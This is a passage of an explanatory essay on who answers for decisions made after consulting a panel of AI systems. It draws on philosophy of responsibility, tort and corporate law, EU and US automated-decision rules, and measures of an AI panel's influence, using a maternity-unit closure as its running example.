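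Agreement about what will happen also leaves open what to do about it. Suppose all five systems forecast, correctly, that closing the unit would prevent three serious injuries a year by bringing scarce midwives together at a larger hospital, and would cause two a year among women who live far away. If every injury counts equally, closure is better by one injury a year. But the director might think it worse for a hospital to create a new danger for remote villages than to leave an existing danger in place. If each injury caused by closure counts w times as much as an injury prevented, keeping the unit open is better whenever

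2w > 3

or, in other words, whenever w is more than 1.5. The forecast contains no information about what w should be.

If the systems also agreed on w, that would show that the weighting is common in the text they learned from, or that the companies trained them to favour it, but not that the district's residents accept it. Recommendations also don't always show that they contain a weighting. Susienka's example is a program that banks use to judge creditworthiness. Its designers may have decided that protecting the bank from bad loans matters more than assessing each applicant accurately, in which case it will turn away some people who would have repaid. A loan officer who took the output for a neutral measurement would be applying the designers' values without knowing it.

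Finally, the decision-maker owes the people affected a justification. Susienka argues that anyone facing a life-altering decision deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what it means for their particular life and communicates it to them. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". The duty holds even when an AI system would have reached the right answer, and it arises from relationships such as doctor and patient, judge and defendant, or fellow citizens. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which.

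The hospital's patients formally got a human decision, because the director signed it. But if she read only the last line of each system's answer, she did not bear the decision's weight in Susienka's sense.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, explains why information alone would not satisfy an injured person. A leaked transcript might tell the patient everything about how the closure happened, but she would still have nobody who owed her the explanation and whom she could press for more or release from that duty. Kiener thinks this control matters because it gives injured people an active part in what follows. Without it, their injury is treated like damage to an object.

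### If the convener's reliance was reasonable

A director who followed the best available evidence might object that she did nothing wrong, and if so, she does not deserve blame. Kiener, like Porter and colleagues, holds that blame requires fault. A director who had tested the systems, checked the summary with the midwives and arranged extra ambulances would not be at fault, even if a rare complication injured someone.

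She would still have to answer, and she could do so by giving the evidence that her reliance was reasonable. The objection is therefore a good reason not to blame her, but it does not remove her duty to answer. An injury does not prove that she was careless. Wolf notes that people suspect fault more readily once someone is hurt, often because they cannot tell how risky the behaviour was beforehand. If relying on the panel was careless, it was equally careless in every district where nobody was harmed.

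Deferring to experts can excuse a mistake about facts, but only if the decision-maker had good grounds to trust them on that subject and gave them the information they needed. A patient who takes the wrong pill on a competent doctor's instructions is blameless, unless she concealed an allergy. For an AI panel, good grounds would include some evidence of how the systems perform on similar questions and how often they make the same mistakes.

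Deference is a much weaker excuse on questions of value than on questions of fact. If the director told the women in the remote villages that five systems had rated the extra danger to them acceptable, they could reply that she must have found it acceptable too, or she would not have signed. A person can reasonably believe a forecast she cannot check. But if she imposes a risk on others because an adviser approves of it, she is endorsing that approval, and they may ask her to defend it.

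### If other people are responsible too

The director could also point to the companies that built the systems, or to a board that had demanded savings. Kiener agrees that harm involving AI usually has many contributors, and that many of them must answer for it, but he denies that this excuses any of them. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, each still answers for the whole death, although how much blame each deserves may depend on how much each contributed.

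A company whose system reported a fall in births that never happened owes an explanation of that error, and a board that wanted the savings by spring owes an explanation of its deadline. The director would still owe her own explanation. She could not excuse herself by saying that the board would have closed the unit anyway, because Thompson rejects that kind of excuse. On Kiener's account, a backup that was never needed did not cause the harm, so the board would answer only for any pressure it actually applied.

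So many people are responsible that a family cannot question every engineer, manager and official who contributed, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out just a few. He suggests that taking responsibility helps, because a person who steps forward gives others permission to hold them answerable. In Kiener's earlier article, the value of stepping forward depends on how close the person was to the outcome and how important their contribution was. The director scores highly on both. A health minister who had never heard of the unit would score badly, and by claiming responsibility might insult the family or draw attention away from those who were involved.

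### If the convener is junior

Suppose the director tells a night manager to ask the five systems each evening whether to send women in labour to another hospital, and to act on the answer. The manager is the convener because he or she has the power to act. One night a woman comes to harm on the way. If conveners must own outcomes in every sense, the manager becomes the director's moral crumple zone, someone with little control who will absorb the blame.

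Kiener discusses a similar-sounding proposal for people at the top. In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a senior military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener replies that the agreement can never make a difference to blame, because whether blame is appropriate depends only on whether the commander was at fault. It would also be unfair to punish a commander who was not at fault and could not foresee what the weapons would do.

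By the same reasoning, a form on which the night manager "accepts full responsibility for decisions made with AI assistance" cannot make the manager blameworthy. Kiener does accept that an employer may make answerability a condition of a job, because being asked for one's reasons is a much lighter burden than being punished. The manager should therefore say what the systems recommended that night and whether anything looked wrong. The director should explain why she gave a manager a medical decision and told them to follow a panel.

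Expecting junior people to take on more and more responsibility would also misread Wolf, who says that the virtue lies in accepting the right amount. She thinks the unlucky driver should feel terrible at first, and that his friends should then remind him how small his fault was. If the night manager apologises to the family, the director should not treat the apology as a confession, and should say publicly how little choice the manager had.

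### If the declaration is empty

Sliwa argues in *Taking Responsibility* that a wrong creates new duties, such as duties to apologise, explain, make amends and respond to the injured person's distress. Taking responsibility means recognising these duties and committing to carry them out, which an empty declaration fails to do.

Her example is Sara, who heads a Cambridge college where a senior member has behaved inappropriately towards a young researcher. Sara meets the researcher, acknowledges how bad it was, apologises on behalf of the college and makes sure the disciplinary process runs its course. She does not feel guilty, and has no reason to, since somebody else did it, but she takes responsibility as head of the institution. If she had coolly offered a sum of money instead, she would have seemed to be trying to make the problem disappear.

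Feeling guilty is not enough either. Sliwa describes a man who breaks a promise to attend a friend's comedy show. He feels bad, but when she is disappointed he angrily tells her what a hard week he has had. The director would resemble him if she said, with real remorse, "I take full responsibility, but five systems agreed," because she would still be using the panel as an excuse.

That some declarations are empty is therefore no reason to drop the duty. If taking responsibility gives others permission to ask questions, as Kiener suggests, then a director who says she takes responsibility and then leaves the room has not taken it. A director who had taken it would release the summary and the systems' answers, meet the family, and find out whether other patients face the same journey without enough ambulances.

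### How much a convener owes

These objections still leave the convener with a duty to answer for the decision. A convener must give their own reasons for it to the people affected, including why they consulted and trusted these systems, and must do their part to repair the harm. The convener deserves blame only for their own faults and need not be the only person who answers.

The more of the process a convener controlled, the more she has to explain. A director who picked the systems, wrote the summary and ended the session when the answers suited her has to justify each of those choices. If a health ministry had supplied the panel and a fixed question, she would have to justify only how she filled in the facts and why she accepted the result. The ministry would have to defend its choice of systems and wording.

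How much a convener is to blame depends partly on their expertise. An obstetrician who ran the hospital should have noticed that a summary without ambulance times was useless, so missing the gap would be a worse fault in her than in an accountant. The accountant's duty is to know the limits of their own judgment. An accountant who closed a maternity unit on the advice of five AI systems, without asking the obstetricians down the corridor, could not plead ignorance of obstetrics. That ignorance would be a fair excuse if no expert was available and the decision could not wait.

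A convener who could not refuse deserves less blame, or none. If the night manager would have been fired for ignoring the panel, most of the fault lies with whoever made that threat. The manager would still owe the family the truth about what happened, but "I had orders to follow the systems, and I told the director I thought it was unsafe" would be a complete answer, and the family would then know whom to question next. Formal power to refuse does not restore the blame if the manager could not realistically use it, for example because they had four minutes to decide and no access to a doctor.

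### Who owns a commitment to follow the panel?

A convener may already have given up the freedom to refuse. Suppose the hospital's board adopts a rule that any unit will close if all five systems recommend it, and that the director may not overrule them. When the patient is injured, the director says she had no choice, and the board says it never made a decision about this unit.

Rubel and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which an agency knows that its staff assess defendants arbitrarily and replaces their judgment with a scoring system whose biases it admits. They do not count this as laundering, because the agency has to justify its decision to use the system and has not hidden that decision. But they call it preemptive laundering to set up a system expressly to avoid having to account for what it does. The hospital's rule could be either, since the board might have adopted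 it because earlier directors had protected units run by their friends, or because it wanted the closures to happen without having to defend any of them.

In both cases the board owns the rule and must answer for its foreseeable effects. It cannot call a mistaken closure unforeseeable merely because it did not know which closure would be the mistake. If one unanimous answer in seven is wrong, as in the earlier example of systems that share half their errors, a board whose rule closes 14 units should expect to close about two by mistake. It might still defend the rule by showing that directors left to their own judgment would have made more mistakes. Whether it deserves blame depends on how carefully it designed the rule. It would be hard to excuse a rule that included no way to stop a closure when the summary lacked an important fact.

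The director has less to answer for under such a rule, but she still bears some responsibility. She wrote the summary, so she controlled the facts the panel's answer depended on. She could also have told the board that the ambulance times were missing and asked it to suspend the rule. If she did that and the board refused, she would have to explain why she carried out the closure instead of resigning, but many people would accept that she had done what she could.

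It would be different if the director had promised the midwives and local mothers that she would do whatever the panel recommended. She would then own both the promise and the closure, since nobody had made her promise. The promise would still have left her a choice. Kiener draws on the philosopher David Owens, for whom the point of a promise is to give its recipient authority over the promiser, including the authority to release them. If the midwives and mothers had begged her to keep the unit open, they would have been releasing her from the promise, and she could not have cited it as a reason to refuse.

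Rules also outlast the people who make them. Every board member who voted for the rule might have retired by the time of the injury. A successor who joined the board the week after the closure neither adopted the rule nor caused the injury. That person is in much the same position as Enoch's citizen, who is not responsible for what the country did but may have a duty to take some responsibility for it. Successors already in office when the unit closed did not adopt the rule either, but they have a weaker excuse because they could have repealed it.

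## When does the law accept reliance on AI advice?

Nguyen and colleagues explain that in American tort law, a human being or a company must bear responsibility for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and awarded damages.

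Air Canada would still have been liable if four more chatbots had given the same advice, but having several AI companies as defendants can affect how much a victim recovers. Suppose a jury values the hospital patient's injury at $100,000 and assigns 85 percent of the fault to the hospital and 3 percent to each of five AI companies. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the hospital is bankrupt, the patient gets $15,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from any one of the companies. Some American states make a defendant liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50 or 51 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest an exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable.

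The hospital director would argue that she relied on good advice. The law treats that defence differently for company directors, professionals and public officials.

### Company directors

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on sources such as the company's records and reports from its officers, its employees or "any other person". If a report comes from an outside adviser, directors must reasonably believe that its subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and the company must have selected the adviser with reasonable care.

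An AI panel does not easily fit this wording, because a chatbot is neither an individual nor an organisation. A board could argue that its advisers were the five AI companies, but those companies never considered the maternity unit, and AI companies commonly warn customers not to treat a chatbot's answers as professional advice. The board could also save the answers and argue that they are company records. A court would probably resist this, because accepting it would turn any outside opinion into a record once somebody filed it and make the conditions on outside advisers pointless.

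The board can more easily rely on an employee. Suppose a Delaware company owns the hospital, and the director gives its board a report recommending closure based on the panel's answers. Section 141(e) plainly covers the board members' reliance on that report because it comes from an employee.

Directors still have to question the advice they rely on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without asking how he arrived at the price. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and held that the state's statute on directors' reliance protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Board members who hear that five AI systems agreed and ask nothing further would be taking a similar risk.

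In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways for shareholders to defeat a claim that directors relied on an expert. Several of these would apply to a laundered panel. Directors who made up their minds before asking did not rely on the answers. Directors who picked three systems out of six after seeing what each recommended would struggle to show they had selected their advisers with care. Expert advice also does not protect directors who fail to consider something so obvious that the failure is grossly negligent, and the missing ambulance times might qualify.

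Consulting the panel could help the board even if section 141(e) does not cover it. Delaware courts ask whether directors informed themselves of the important information reasonably available to them, and the five answers would be some evidence that they tried. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether an AI system, or a panel of them, can be an adviser under the section. The section protects board members against claims that they failed the company. It does not protect a hospital director who has no seat on the board, and it is no defense to the patient's claim for her injury.

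### Negligence

The patient would probably sue the hospital for negligence, and the court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to treat P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. If extra ambulance cover costs $60,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $5 million injury from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, P × L is 0.015 × $5 million, or $75,000. Going without the cover would then be careless.

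Courts rarely have such numbers, but the same reasoning helps show when consulting several AI systems counts as care. Asking a sixth system takes almost no effort, but if it is given the same incomplete summary as the other five, it also does almost nothing to prevent an injury. Calling the ambulance service would do much more. Consulting several systems is good evidence of care only if it could have caught the kind of mistake that led to the harm.

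Following common practice does not necessarily make reliance on AI advice reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had working radios. Few tugs carried such radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A hospital therefore could not defend a careless use of AI panels merely by showing that other hospitals used them in the same way. A court might also one day find a hospital negligent for not consulting an AI system.

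Courts judge doctors mainly by what competent doctors would do. Under the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of people skilled in the profession would accept the treatment as proper. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that a court may reject even the experts' view if it does not withstand logical analysis. Agreement among five AI systems meets neither requirement, so a lawyer defending a doctor who relied on that agreement would need a specialist in the field who supports the treatment and can explain why.

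Under this standard, following a panel's advice has different legal consequences from rejecting it. Suppose the panel recommends the usual treatment, the doctor gives it, and the patient is harmed. The doctor has a good defence, but would have had it without the panel. If the doctor instead rejects the advice and tries something unusual, the patient's lawyer can use the panel's five answers to show that the doctor had a warning.

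Suppose the panel recommended an unusual treatment. A doctor who followed it would need some other justification, because agreement among AI systems does not show that competent doctors would have done the same. A doctor who rejected it and gave the usual treatment would be fairly safe from liability, even if the panel was right. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to use AI advice mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That may change if consulting AI systems becomes part of ordinary medical care.

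No appeal court appears to have decided whether agreement among several AI systems shows reasonable care. A close precedent is *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his draft briefs, checked the results for errors with other AI tools, and filed them without rereading them. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The Court of Appeal fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify the authorities they cite. It did not accept checks by several AI tools as a substitute for the lawyer's own. However, the fine was a penalty for breaking court rules, not a finding of negligence, and the tools had different tasks.

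### Public officials

A public official must usually exercise a power personally or through someone the law authorizes. The official may take advice but may not let the adviser decide. In the English case *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused under a policy of not releasing such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

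The hospital board's rule that a unit must close if all five systems recommend it would face the same objection. English courts allow public bodies to have policies if they remain willing to consider exceptions, but this rule allows none. The health service in England must also involve the public in plans for major changes to services. When a public body consults people, it must do so while the plan can still change, and it must conscientiously consider their responses. The board would therefore still have to involve the mothers who use the unit, even if all five systems recommended closing it.

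The best-known case on officials' use of AI advice is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS program rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its formula was secret, that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program wrongly took his sex into account.

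The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use such a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

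In a concurrence, Chief Justice Roggensack put the distinction more simply, writing that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This rule is hard to enforce. The trial judge had said at a hearing after sentencing that he used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, and any judge who had relied on the score could say the same.

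*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and no court appears to have applied it to a panel of programs. Its reasoning would not change much if five programs had rated Loomis high risk. Five scores based on group data would still not assess him individually, and the judge would still need reasons that supported the sentence without them. Judge Newsom's experiment with three chatbots in *Deleon* would easily meet this requirement, since the court's decision did not depend on it.

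The duty to give reasons can be a greater obstacle to laundering than the ban on letting others decide. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An agency that said only "five systems agreed" could not offer a better justification after being sued. Adopting an AI system's reasons does not help if those reasons are unlawful. For example, blaming ChatGPT did not help the government defend its cancellation of humanities grants.

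### How much influence counts

Some newer rules give people rights when an automated system has had enough influence on a decision about them. These rules cover decisions about individuals, so they don't apply to closing a maternity unit, however many patients that affects. But they could apply if a hospital asked five AI systems whether to interview a midwife for a job, all five advised against it, and a manager rejected her.

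Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result.

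The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

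It is unclear how this applies to a panel. A manager who follows whatever most of the five systems recommend draws strongly on the panel, but perhaps not on any one system. The court's reasoning suggests that this should not matter. It did not want people to lose protection because two companies had divided the work, and dividing it among five systems could also take that protection away. But *SCHUFA* was about one score, and no court appears to have ruled on a case involving several.

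California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) cautions businesses that the regulations define these terms more narrowly than they might assume. A person counts as making the decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

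A manager who reads only the five recommendations therefore does not count as making the decision, even if she signs it. If she consults a panel of AI systems, she might also need to know that they share many of their errors, since she could hardly interpret their agreement without knowing this. If she meets all three conditions, California's rules do not apply. They also exempt many smaller businesses. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year, though the rules can still cover a business below it because of the amount of personal data it handles or sells.

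Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a lower bar. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision in a field such as employment, lending or healthcare. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out.

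| Rule | What triggers it | Manager reads only the five recommendations | Manager also studies the application and weighs the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | Decision based solely on automated processing | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Output materially influences the decision | Covered | Covered if the advice affected the outcome |

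### Colorado's presumption and its rule on fault

It is hard to prove that advice affected an outcome, since the manager might have rejected the midwife anyway. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), an October 2026 draft of Colorado's rules therefore presumed that a recommendation had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and the decision matched it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the manager had independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Internal documents telling staff to treat the output as authoritative would count against the employer.

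Colorado adopted its final rules on 19 November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that an AI output may count as materially influencing a decision under these rules if the decision-maker reviewed it, or if someone used it to narrow the information the decision-maker considered. The rules could therefore cover a manager who interviews mainly the applicants an AI tool ranked highest.

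This creates a problem for anyone who wants to blame a decision on a panel of AI systems. If the manager tells the midwife that five systems agreed she was unsuitable, the manager has supplied evidence that the systems influenced the decision. To escape the law, the manager would have to argue that their advice hardly mattered, and then she could not use it as an excuse.

If all five systems agreed and she had decided to follow the majority, changing any one output would not have changed the result. She could also argue, then, that no output affected the outcome. Accepting this argument would let employers avoid the law by consulting more systems, so a court would have good reason to consider the five outputs together. Colorado's law does not directly address this point, and no court has ruled on it.

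The law can also apply to ordinary chatbots. It excludes certain technology that communicates in natural language, but only if nobody intends to use it for such decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. A manager who asks five chatbots whom to interview clearly intends to use them for an employment decision.

The law also bars an organisation from defending itself against a state or federal claim by pointing out that it used automated technology in the decision. In a discrimination suit under state law, courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the employer and how much with the developers. A developer is liable only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to.

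Suppose the midwife shows that the systems marked her down for a long maternity leave. If all five companies had forbidden customers to use their chatbots for hiring and had never promoted or agreed to that use, these provisions would leave the hospital alone at fault. If the companies had marketed the chatbots for hiring, each could still argue that the other four systems would have produced the same rejection. If that argument worked for one company, it would work for all five, and again only the hospital would be at fault. A court would have to decide whether a system can have "materially influenced" a decision that would have been the same without it.

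The midwife has some rights even if she doesn't sue. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the hospital must describe in plain language what role the technology played. She can also ask for a human review, which the hospital must provide if that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant original evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. Under the October draft, the hospital could not use another AI system to do this review.

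The Colorado law exempts most hospitals from many of its duties for decisions about patients, but not for decisions about employment. According to Mondaq, Colorado's Department of Law also believes the law does not apply to state and local governments, so a hospital run by a local authority might be completely exempt.

Enforcement may start later than January because xAI, which makes Grok, has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and that the state's attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Private individuals cannot sue under the new disclosure rules, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law.

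### Explaining an AI system's role in Europe

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

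Systems intended for recruitment are generally high-risk under the Act, but an ordinary chatbot is not. An organisation that changes a chatbot's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on its provider's legal duties. The hospital might take on those duties by turning five general-purpose chatbots into a panel for screening midwives, though it is uncertain whether just asking them for advice would be enough.

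The starting date of the right to an explanation is also uncertain. Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the right seems to have started on time. But the postponement appears to include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, and an employer could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain until that provision applies.

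The GDPR may already entitle an applicant in Europe to an explanation if the decision was fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company refused a woman a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that giving her only a complex formula would not be enough.

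Neither that judgment nor Article 86 deals with a panel. Article 86 refers to "the AI system" in the singular, so a hospital might give the midwife five short explanations, each stating that one system had advised against an interview. She would not learn from them whether the manager required all five to agree, or had asked eight systems and ignored three. She could argue strongly that such facts are among the "main elements of the decision", but no court appears to have ruled on this.

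## How can the panel's influence be measured and disclosed?

A rejected applicant or an injured patient can learn how an AI panel influenced a decision only if someone has measured that influence. One test is to ask whether the convener would have decided differently without the panel. Another is to ask what the convener would have done if the panel had disagreed. The two questions can have different answers in the hospital director's case.

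| Without the panel | If the panel had opposed closure | What the panel did |
|---|---|---|
| She closes the unit | She closes it anyway | Gave her something to cite |
| She closes the unit | She keeps it open | Passed up a chance to stop the closure |
| She keeps it open | She keeps it open | Changed her mind |

Comparing the decision with the one the director would have made without a panel would miss the case in the middle row, where she took the advice seriously and happened to get the answer she expected. Nobody can observe these alternatives directly, because she made the decision only once.

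### A view recorded beforehand

The simplest method is for the director to write down her view before she consults the panel and compare it with her final decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and Tsuchiya and Baba used it to test panels of AI advisers. Recording confidence before and after the advice, as they did, also shows when advice makes people surer without changing their answers.

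When the judgments are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the director first thinks there is a 40 percent chance that closing the unit would make patients safer. After seeing the panel's average estimate of 90 percent, she revises hers to 70. The weight of advice is 30/50, or 0.6, meaning she moved 60 percent of the way towards the panel. If she had started at 90 percent, the denominator would have been zero. The formula therefore cannot measure the influence of advice that matches what she already thought, even if the match persuaded her to stop looking for objections.

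The method also depends on the director recording her first view honestly. If she wants cover, she can write "undecided", which makes the panel look more influential than it was. Giving a dated note to the board's secretary prevents her from rewriting it later, but not from misstating her view in the first place. Even an honest note can affect her decision, because people may cling to a position once they have written it down. And if she changes her mind because two midwives resign while she is reading the answers, the change will look like the panel's influence.

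### Overrides across many cases

A convener who uses panels regularly leaves more evidence. Suppose a manager records her own view of each of 100 job applicants, then consults a panel, which disagrees with her about ten of them. If she overrides the panel on four of those ten, she has rejected its advice in 40 percent of the cases where they disagreed. Her override rate across all 100 applicants is only 4 percent, which could look like rubber-stamping to someone who didn't know how often the panel agreed with her first view.

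A high override rate can also mislead. Suppose a health minister consults panels about 30 proposed unit closures. The minister follows all 20 recommendations to close a unit but rejects eight of the ten recommendations to keep one open. The override rate is 27 percent, which may suggest independent judgment, but the minister closed 28 of the 30 units and could cite a panel for 20 of them. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of recommendation would show that the minister overrode panels only when they opposed closure.

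*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes that organisations record the data, the model version and any human override for every automated decision, and treat a change in the override rate as a possible warning sign. Solozobov concedes that these records cannot distinguish a reviewer who thinks about each case from one who does not. A manager who knows that someone is watching the override rate could reject a few unimportant recommendations to stop it from looking too low.

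### The same decision with different advice

The most convincing test would repeat the decision with different advice. The director has already read the panel's advice, so researchers could instead give 60 other hospital managers the same file and randomly assign them to see no recommendations, five for closure, or five against it.

Suppose 8 of the 20 managers without a panel close the unit, compared with 14 of the 20 who see a panel unanimously support closure. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 59 points. The managers also don't face an angry town, and their average response may differ from this director's.

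For routine decisions, an organisation could randomly withhold the panel's advice in some real cases to see what happens without it. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky was a rough version of this, since it compared judges' decisions before and after they began receiving a recommendation. To find out what happens when the panel disagrees, the organisation would have to give some decision-makers false advice, which would be hard to justify if it could harm real applicants or patients.

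### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different kind of measure, based on how the outcome depended on each participant. Anyone who did not help cause it scores 0. Everyone else scores

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make that participant pivotal. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

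Suppose the director plans to follow the majority of her five systems but can reject their advice, and all five recommend closure. A system would become pivotal only if two others changed their answers, so k is 2 and each system scores 1/3. The director could have stopped the closure whatever anyone else did, so her k is 0 and she scores 1.

| Votes for and against closure | Rule the director follows | Each system that favoured closure | Director, free to reject |
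|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | Majority | 1 | 1 |
| 4–1 | Majority | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5–0 | Majority | 1/3 | 1 |
| 101–0 | Majority | 1/51 | 1 |
| 5–0 | All must agree | 1 | 1 |

The total of these scores varies from case to case, and in the 5–0 case under majority rule it is 8/3. Consulting more systems lowers each system's score but leaves the director's at 1, so by this measure she cannot dilute her responsibility by enlarging the panel. If she would have closed the unit whatever the panel recommended, the systems score 0, because they did not cause the closure. The calculation therefore depends on the same counterfactual facts that the other measures are meant to establish.

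The score also depends on how one describes the case. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, she can score 1. Similarly, the figure of 1/3 comes from a description that includes the five answers but not where they came from. Suppose a complete summary would have led most of the systems to oppose closure, and the director would have followed them. If the description includes the summary the systems were given, whoever wrote it scores 1.

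Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. The marksmen know that only one of them has live bullets, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

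Suppose the director thought there was a 2 percent chance that closing the unit would seriously injure someone within a year. Her degree of blame for such an injury is 0.02. If the ambulance times would have raised her estimate to 20 percent, her degree of blame relative to what she should have known is 0.2. A falsely reassuring panel can reduce her blame relative to what she believed, but not her blame relative to what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect.

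The measure deliberately leaves out people's intentions and their other options, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgments. A director who relied honestly on the panel and one who used it as an excuse can both score 1. The systems also get positive scores even though they cannot be held accountable, so a score of 1/3 does not justify assigning a third of the blame to a chatbot.

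A related definition helps when the convener is not free to refuse. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines people as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Someone who acts last and knows what everyone else has chosen can often do so, as the director can when she is able to reject the panel's advice.

Suppose the hospital's board has made the majority's recommendation binding, and all five systems recommend closure. Neither the director nor any single system could have kept the unit open, so none of them is responsible in this sense. But the board could have left the final choice to the director, which would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible for any closure. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is accountable, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that if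 everyone acts once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some level.

### A model disclosure

None of these measures helps the public unless the convener publishes the facts behind them. Suppose the director had consulted her panel twice. She could have published this when she announced the closure, with the products' real names instead of letters:

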